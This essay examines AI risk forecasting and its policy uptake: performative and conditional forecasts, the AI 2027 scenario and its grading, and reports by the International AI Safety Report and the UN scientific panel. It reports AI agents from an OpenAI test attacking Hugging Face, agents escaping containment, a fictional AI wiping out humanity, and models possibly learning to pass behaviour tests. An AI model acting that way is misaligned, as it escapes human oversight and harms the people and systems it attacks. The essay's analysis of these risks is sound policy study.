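Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a good record on other questions wouldn't show who is best at forecasting extinction. The tournament's scores, published a year after their essay, fit that claim. The estimates have not converged after two more years of evidence about AI.

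They also advised officials who trusted any of the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice has held up poorly, because the superforecasters turned out to be no more accurate than the experts overall and considerably less accurate on AI. The suspicion that forecasters are biased towards alarm also looks weaker, since most of them underestimated what AI would be able to do. They could still be exaggerating the danger, because someone can underestimate a technology's progress and still overestimate its risks.

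The claim that refusing to give numbers hides a judgement is a matter of logic, so the events of 2025 and 2026 couldn't refute it, but they did strengthen the case for indicators. In a study of AI and biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level before 2030, but it did in early 2025. An official who had read the study would have known that, by the experts' own estimates, the risk was now five times higher, even though no epidemic had occurred against which to score those estimates. The 1.5% is still a judgement, but the experts made it before they knew that it would soon apply.

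Indicators are much less useful if nobody commits to a response. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if, for example, AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, or AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He writes that these things have now happened, and complains that many people simply choose a new sign and put off worrying until it appears.

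People who discard a warning sign once it appears may have good reasons. A system that can prove theorems wouldn't necessarily harm people, so theorem proving may have been a poor choice of sign 20 years ago. But if people can always discard a sign after it appears, it can't be used to test a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

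### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A public warning can change the risk it describes, and then it's unclear what an accurate forecast would be.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, a problem economists and political scientists were debating long before AI. If a newspaper predicts that a candidate will win 60% of the vote, some voters may join the winning side and others may rally to the underdog, so publishing the prediction may make it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* showed that this needn't happen with price forecasts, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* showed the same for elections. In both cases, a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for it. As long as a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the result, at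 least one forecast will come true even after people have heard it.

However, officials often react in jumps, because they either pass a law or don't. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 30% if officials ignore it and 5% if they act, and they act only if the published forecast is 20% or more. Any forecast below 20% then leaves the risk at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or more reduces it to 5%, so no published forecast can match the risk that follows. If a forecaster changed her forecast each year to the risk that followed the last one, she would alternate between 30% and 5% for ever.

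The Brier score no longer rewards honesty here either. The table shows the score she should expect for different forecasts.

| Published forecast | Officials' response | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ignore | 30% | 0.27 |
| 19% | Ignore | 30% | 0.22 |
| 20% | Act | 5% | 0.07 |
| 30% | Act | 5% | 0.11 |

Her best choice is to publish 20%, although she knows that the risk will then be 5%. The proof that a forecaster does best by stating her true belief assumes that her forecast doesn't affect the event.

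With a more gradual response, a forecast can be accurate, but the accurate forecast may not be the best one to publish. Suppose the risk is 30% without precautions, and each percentage point of published risk, up to 25, prompts enough precaution to lower the actual risk by one point. If the forecaster publishes 15%, the risk will be 15%, and her forecast will be exactly right. If she publishes 25%, the risk will be 5%. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would publish 15%, even though that leaves the risk three times as high as publishing 25% would.

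Predictions can also change outcomes in machine learning. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a predictive model stable if it is still the best fit after people have reacted to it. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on new data will bring it close to a stable one if the reactions are mild enough. They also show that a different model might be more accurate than the stable one after people have reacted to it.

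A forecast of rapid AI progress may help make itself true, since it can attract investment that speeds up progress. A warning of catastrophe, if people heed it, is more likely to help prevent what it predicts.

### Two forecasts in place of one

In the example of the officials who act at 20%, the forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, a 30% risk if officials do nothing and 5% if they act. Both can be true, and neither becomes false when officials respond. Officials also learn that acting would reduce the risk by 25 percentage points, which they couldn't learn from a single number. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare "20%" whether anything they do would change it.

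Conditional forecasts of AI risk are hard to write because AI has no natural baseline. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out in a comment that the risk from an asteroid has one, which is what happens if nobody tries to deflect it. Climate forecasters can likewise estimate emissions without any climate policy. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable even without regulation, in order to sell them, so "if officials do nothing" could mean many different things. A forecaster therefore has to name the policy, such as a law requiring outside testing before release, and say what she assumes companies will do without it.

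She also has to make clear that she is estimating the policy's effect. Suppose half of all possible futures are dangerous, with a 50% risk of disaster if governments do nothing and 20% if they act. In the other half, the risk is 2% without action and 1% with it. Governments can partly tell which kind of future they are in, so they act in nine out of ten of the dangerous futures and one in ten of the safer ones. Disaster would then occur in 18% of the futures where governments acted and 7% of those where they didn't. Acting would seem to more than double the risk, even though it cuts the risk by at least half in both kinds of future. Bettors who only have to guess what will happen could produce the same misleading pair of estimates.

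When officials act on a warning, the forecast is accurate only if it was right about the risk both with and without their action. If no disaster follows, that doesn't show whether the forecaster was right, since someone who raised a false alarm could also say that the warning worked. Suppose she forecast a 30% chance of disaster without action and a 5% chance with it. If officials act, only the 5% forecast can be tested directly.

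She can make the 30% partly testable by predicting what will happen where people ignore her. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent enormous sums repairing software that might fail because it stored only the last two digits of the year. Very little went wrong, and those who had given the warnings credited the repairs. Sceptics pointed out that countries which had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers and had benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both sides came up with their explanations after seeing the result. A forecaster who had published a predicted failure rate for the unprepared countries in 1999 could have been scored on it within weeks.

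## What happened when the AI 2027 scenario reached policymakers?

AI 2027 states that its goal is accuracy, but it is written as a thriller. Its team has graded it in public since it was published, so it is a good case for comparing a forecast's accuracy with the attention it gets.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself, and they produce superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the company's leading model, and both countries cut corners on safety to get ahead. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of the AI, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

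Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on forecasting at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, to write the scenario. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by RAND, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

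AI 2027 says in its introduction, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and states that the scenario is not a recommendation. In a footnote, the authors add that they hope the events they describe won't happen. They offered prizes for the best rival scenarios and invited sceptics to bet against them. One sceptic bet $100 that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

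### Why 2027?

When the scenario came out, none of its authors thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive as early as it does in the story. Alexander's launch blog post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The other authors' medians fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower.

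He gave two reasons for keeping 2027. It was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and changing it would have been annoying.

A forecaster's most likely year can come before her median year when her probabilities have a long tail of later dates. The table shows an invented example.

| When the intelligence explosion happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 10% | 10% |
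| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 19% | 51% |
| 2029 | 12% | 63% |
| 2030 | 8% | 71% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | 100% |

Here 2027 is more likely than any other single year, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2028. Someone with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 her best guess for the year while giving a 68% chance that the event will come later.

The team's real forecasts have a long tail of late dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland gave a 10% chance of this happening by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The first two dates are less than three years apart, while the last two are more than 40 years apart.

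The tail is long mainly because many things can delay AI and few can speed it up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A scenario that includes only likely events will leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them happens. A scenario built from the most likely event at each step will therefore usually show AI progressing faster than its author expects.

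AI 2027's authors published their real medians on the first day, so they didn't misstate their beliefs, but they did choose what to emphasise in the title. By the test from the Red River flood, a forecast is slanted if readers would change their estimate on learning what was left out, and anyone who knew only the title would have. Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a *New York Times* interview with Kokotajlo, ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

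Any year in the title would probably have turned out wrong, since no single year had a probability near 50%. But the authors knew that 2027 was more likely to be too early than too late. They could have put "a fast scenario" in the subtitle without losing much attention.

### Who read it, and what did they do?

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on other podcasts, including those of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the legal publication Lawfare. Lawfare's host told them that some readers had praised the report's clarity while others had doubts about its "speculative leaps".

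The most important reader was JD Vance, the US vice president. He told Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

This is conceptual use at most. Vance took a question about losing control of AI seriously, and the scenario may have helped him do so. But he answered it in terms of competition with China, and he had been thinking that way before he read the scenario. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

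Congress also began to discuss superintelligence that summer. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which lawmakers showed an awareness of the subject that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announces a bill to require that highly capable AI be safe. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of three witnesses, calls superintelligence a race of "humanity against time" and asks Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control.

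AI 2027 may have contributed to this change of mood, but the speakers drew on several other sources. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker. Beall cited warnings from Nobel laureates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that his company expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. Any conceptual influence the scenario had on the hearing would be very hard to separate from the influence of these other sources.

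Advocates used the forecast more directly. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* linked the predictions to national security audits of advanced AI, which the group had already recommended to the Trump administration. This is symbolic use, though by lobbyists rather than officials. A co-author of the scenario had founded the group, so this example doesn't show that the forecast persuaded anyone new.

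Kokotajlo addressed a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. In his testimony (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He recommended that AI companies be much more transparent and cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from around half to, for example, 10%.

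Kokotajlo's five-minute speech didn't mention AI 2027, and the senators had a more immediate reason to hold the hearing. In July, AI agents from an OpenAI test had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley had written to OpenAI about the subcommittee's plans to investigate and asked it to answer 16 questions by October 1. The scenario's fame may have helped Kokotajlo get invited. But a well-known former OpenAI forecaster was also useful support for a senator who had already decided to investigate, so inviting him was probably partly symbolic use.

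Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that another warning "jolted awake" some members of Congress that September, when a resigning Anthropic researcher said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

There seems to be no public evidence that the scenario changed a policy decision, such as a law, an order or a budget.

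### Did readers see a case for racing China?

Some critics thought the scenario had done harm. One argued that readers widely took it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI, and cited Vance's answer about a pause as proof. In this critic's view, the arms race drives most of the plot, and the thriller elements obscure the safety message. Chinese AI is never trustworthy in the story, while American AI sometimes is, so a reader could easily conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same task.

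A defender replied that policymakers in Washington had been worrying about China for more than a decade and would have seen any new technology in terms of that worry. He was struck that a vice president had discussed a pause at all and hadn't dismissed it.

The plot gives each side some support. In one ending, racing leads to human extinction, which makes the scenario an odd argument for racing. But even in the happier ending, the president shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's trailing American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. This lets the United States slow down without giving up its lead. An official who wanted to stay ahead of China could find a plan for it in either ending.

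Conceptual use generally carries this risk. A long story conveys dozens of ideas, and readers tend to keep those that fit what they already believe, whereas a probability conveys only one idea, which readers can at worst misremember. The authors had much less control over which chapter a vice president would remember than over how accurate each chapter was.

Another commentator thought the team should spend less time on research and more time meeting the 100 to 1,000 people who matter most, answering their objections and helping to draft legislation. That fits the trial in which congressional offices that met researchers introduced more bills mentioning research. Such meetings would also have let the team find out what Vance had concluded and tell him if he had misread the scenario.

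### Can a good story persuade people of something false?

Alexander hoped the scenario would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Critics of storytelling worry about the first hope, because a vivid account can make a date feel plausible whether or not it is right.

Psychologists have good evidence for this worry. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the typical estimate for it was more than three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason for the break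 in relations, so they could picture it more easily.

AI 2027 contains far more than two steps, and the uncertainty grows with each one, as it did in the chain of inferences about Iraq's weapons. Ten steps that are each 90% likely given the ones before have a 35% chance of all happening. Adding detail makes the scenario more convincing even though it lowers the chance that all of it will happen.

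Kokotajlo and his coauthors answer that detail also makes a forecast easier to check. They complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and say that writing out the whole story made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Concrete predictions also let people judge years later who was right. The group had some reason to think it could make such predictions well, because in 2021 Kokotajlo had published a similar but less polished scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. He also made mistakes, such as expecting a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come.

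Both sides are right, but about different readers. Someone who goes through AI 2027's predictions one by one in 2026 can learn a lot about its authors' judgement. But most policymakers are among those who read the story in May 2025 and felt its full effect before almost any of it could be checked.

The obvious remedy is to print a probability beside each major step, so that readers can see that the authors considered the whole sequence unlikely. The story would probably lose some of its force, but only the force that the authors' beliefs didn't support.

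### How accurate has it been?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project released the first full grading of the scenario. It compared each measurable prediction with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so an event predicted for 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

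AI 2027's forecasts erred in both directions. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its authors also found an error in the scenario's graph of the length of software tasks that AI could complete. Progress was 66% as fast as the original curve predicted, but 104% as fast as the corrected curve predicted.

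Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose a method that flatters them. The team reported that a simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they preferred the lower figure because they thought it was a better guide. After more data came in, they revised the estimate to about 75% in July and 70% to 90% in August.

The forecasters' expectations about the future changed more than the grades did. In the scenario, companies fully automate coding around the start of 2027. The table shows when the two lead forecasters actually expected this to happen, defined as the point when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

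| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January Kokotajlo, the lead author, expected the milestone almost three years later than in the story he had published nine months before. By August the gap was less than a year. The forecasters gave reasons for the changes, including faster growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete and, in Kokotajlo's case, how impressive he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasters who care about accuracy should revise and explain their forecasts in this way. But the website's million visitors had seen one date, and few of them probably followed the revisions.

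### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts back to 2027. They all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive that year unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best humans without any AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

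The main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario.

That partly vindicates AI 2027, but the update also gives reason for caution about the forecasters' methods. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. They weren't sure why the model had failed, yet they produced one of their new forecasts by rerunning it and keeping only the results that matched METR's figure. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and admitted there might be errors.

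The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings but grew doubtful on reflection. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people were changing their minds too quickly. His first objection is that Anthropic's speed-up is evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's report doesn't address that.

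He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. In one model, doubling that computing power relative to the trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if the effects multiply, a twofold speed-up would still leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain.

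Tadepalli's stronger argument concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best AI models, which he finds hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using AI models, the typical answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. He calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times, and he expects the true figure to be only a little higher.

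These objections weaken the forecast for all white-collar work more than the one for AI research. If Tadepalli is right about the first step from AI research to all white-collar work, METR's measurements and the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher could both be correct even if superintelligence is still years away.

The 2027 date soon appeared again in news for officials. On November 19, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Nextgov, a news site for US federal officials, that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Anyone who read only that headline would have missed Tadepalli's doubts, just as readers of the 2025 headline had missed the authors' medians.

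### Does a separate recommendation help?

In July 2026 the team published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which presents its plan as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies make their AI research public, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders, so nobody is racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

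Kokotajlo told officials what he wanted and accepted that they might refuse, which is close to the opposite of slanting a forecast. He also seems willing to forecast their response, since Lawfare reports that he soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

The second document answers the charge that the authors disguised a recommendation as a prediction, and makes it much harder to claim that they want the United States to race China. But by the time it appeared, anyone who concluded in 2025 that they wanted a race had had 15 months to act on that belief.

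Publishing the forecast and the plan separately does less to reassure an official who suspects that the authors' politics affect their dates, because the same people wrote both and the case for the plan depends on the forecast. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* on its website as a "forecast and recommendation", and the document opens with AI 2027's prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The November update also contains both new dates and a call for an industry-wide pause. An official who knows what the authors want has reason to check their numbers, and their published models, grades and revisions at least let him do so.

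### Attention came before accuracy

The scenario's accuracy can't explain its fame, because Vance read it and a million people visited the website in the spring of 2025, when almost none of its predictions had come due. Kokotajlo's reputation for accuracy helped, since journalists kept mentioning his 2021 scenario. But that earlier scenario had won him a job at OpenAI and little attention from politicians. The new one had a professional writer, a dramatic plot and a year in its title. It also came out when far more people were worried about AI, so its style can't be the only reason it drew more attention.

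By the time there was evidence that AI 2027 had been roughly right about the pace of AI progress, officials had other reasons to worry, including the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having "just come around" to the idea of AI safety. To credit AI 2027 with that change, someone would have to find it in the memos, drafts and meetings behind a particular decision, and show that the decision would have gone differently without it.

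## How do official AI advisory bodies handle the choice?

AI 2027's team ended up publishing its forecast and its policy plan as separate documents. The two main international advisory bodies on AI assess evidence for governments but officially do not recommend policies. An expert group that advised California's governor did recommend policies, and the governor signed a law along similar lines less than four months later.

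| Body | Who set it up | Who controls the text | Does it forecast? | Does it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at a 2023 summit | The expert authors | Scenarios without probabilities, and some survey forecasts | Officially no |
| UN scientific panel | The UN General Assembly, 2025 | Its 40 members | Stages of progress without dates | Officially no |
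| California working group | The state's governor, 2024 | The expert authors | Discusses risks without probabilities | Yes |

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. Its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts have the final say over the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments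 approve the summaries line by line.

The report is built around what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects builds up slowly. Officials may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report concentrates on new dangers from the most capable systems, because that is where the evidence is thinnest and the dilemma is worst.

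The 2026 report has several new features meant to make it more useful to officials. Each section now includes a passage on the challenges policymakers face, and the report adds four OECD scenarios for 2030 and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
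| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long computer tasks | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The paper calls all four scenarios plausible but doesn't say how likely each one is. An official can use them to check whether a plan would still work if progress stopped or sped up. But they range from stagnation to machines that surpass human thinking, so as a set they could hardly turn out wrong, and without probabilities nobody can give them a Brier score. "Plausible" is also as vague as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could do far more than in 2025, so the first scenario, in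 which progress stalls, was obsolete. That doesn't count against the paper's accuracy, because it gave no probability for a stall.

The survey forecasts are more informative. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An official who would prepare for such a jump only if its chance were at least 10% would prepare if he trusted the specialists, but not if he trusted the superforecasters. The authors report both figures without choosing between them. They add that the estimate rose to 18% for futures in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, which gives officials a specific development to watch for. That estimate must be the superforecasters', since the specialists' was already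 20%.

Some of the new passages come close to advice, including the statements that gaps in the evidence make "contingency planning across multiple scenarios essential" and that it will be important to monitor indicators such as how well AI does on real-world tasks. Both are in effect recommendations, though few officials would object to them.

Governments have noticed the report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes an hour-long session that February in which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed it with Bengio. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings on its website and names the Australian expert on the advisory panel. But Australia and Britain both helped produce the report, so their interest isn't surprising, and neither example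 shows that the report changed a decision.

The UN's scientific panel adopted the idea of the evidence dilemma and cited the report as its source, which is the clearest sign of conceptual use. But this is weak evidence that the idea has spread, because Bengio, who led the report, also co-chairs the panel.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than representatives of their countries. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel writes annual reports and shorter briefs that are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. UN officials provide support but don't review or approve the findings, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control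 Came Together* (2026).

The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers only non-military uses of AI. Its preliminary report (2026) therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological risks where they concern the military. Governments that want a complete picture need other sources for some of the most serious risks.

The panel first met in March 2026 and released the preliminary report on July 1, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The timing was good for uptake but left only four months for the work. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point, so readers can't assume all 40 members agree with any particular sentence.

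The preliminary report describes possible futures in the short, medium and long term but doesn't give dates for them. The long-term future includes AI agents that improve themselves and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". An official can't tell whether to expect this in three years or thirty, and nobody will be able to check whether the panel expected it too early or too late.

The panel also changed the evidence dilemma slightly. In Bengio's earlier report, waiting is risky, but so is acting early, because early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful. The panel's summary says that policymakers need evidence to decide, but that it may be too late by the time they have it. The main text mentions that acting now means acting with "insufficient scientific grounding", but doesn't explain what harm a bad rule could do. A reader who sees only the summary will probably conclude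 that governments should hurry.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew that conclusion at once. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that he told governments at the launch, "do not wait," and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged leaders to use the evidence to act "without delay". Guterres had called for global AI rules long before the panel existed, so this is mostly symbolic use of the evidence. Still, the panel's one-sided summary of the dilemma made it easy for him to present his own view as a scientific conclusion.

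The panel sometimes makes its own suggestions. It writes that a balanced approach to governing AI would combine binding laws with softer measures such as voluntary commitments and technical standards. It calls regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. That may well be true, but the UN appointed the panel, which was writing for a UN conference, so it is hard to see this as a neutral summary of research.

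### How the panel described a risk it wouldn't estimate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on September 21, 2026, about the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents from an OpenAI test. On its web page for the brief, the panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how people might lose control of AI. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the press release, the panel adds that this uncertainty is no evidence that AI agents will stay controllable, and that stopping one incident doesn't show that people could stop the next. In the brief, the panel notes that some experts think human extinction is plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and concludes that "[n]o reliable estimate" exists.

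The panel's position is consistent, since a risk that nobody can estimate may still exist. The panel also has good reason to withhold a number. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best and points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a company reports good results on tests of its model's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the model has simply learned to do well on such tests.

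But officials who get no estimate from the panel still act on an implicit one, which may come from a lobbyist. The panel could have reported the range of published estimates along with its doubts about them. It did something similar for the economy in July, when it set out forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity that differed by a factor of ten or more. It also gave the median from a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters, about 1.2% a year by 2030. The panel had reason to treat the two subjects differently, because economists have decades of productivity data and nobody has comparable data on losing control of AI. But it still didn't show officials how far experts disagree about catastrophe.

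Definitions affect how frightening the same facts sound. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it said that systems at the time weren't capable of this. The UN panel uses the term for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An incident that engineers eventually halt can meet the panel's definition but not the report's. Much of the change in the evidence was real, but someone who reads the February report and then the September brief may think the danger has grown more than it has.

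Although the panel refused to predict, the press release was blunt. Its headline said that the key risk factors for loss of control had come together, and its text said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also quoted panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The brief lists practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but recommends none of them. Yet the UN's own news service headlined its story *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026). Most people will have learned of the brief from that headline or a similar one.

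The panel published the brief before it had been edited, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. The timing was good for getting attention, but neither the meeting nor the press coverage shows whether any government acted differently as a result.

### Political balance and blame

Some critics doubt that the panel can be independent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how governments argued over the panel's design. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed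 a vague resolution that didn't explain how the panel's rules would be made. By contrast, the climate panel's member governments decide its procedures, including those on conflicts of interest.

Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding such people, however, would exclude much of the expertise on the most advanced systems. He adds that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The climate panel takes six or seven years over an assessment, which leaves time for extensive review, but officials dealing with AI can't wait that long.

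Other critics object to the panel's language. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that policymakers who start from the panel's definition of AI will overlook the people responsible. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023, and the UN panel now writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning objectives or anyone who chose them. The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, since Salvaggio also quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

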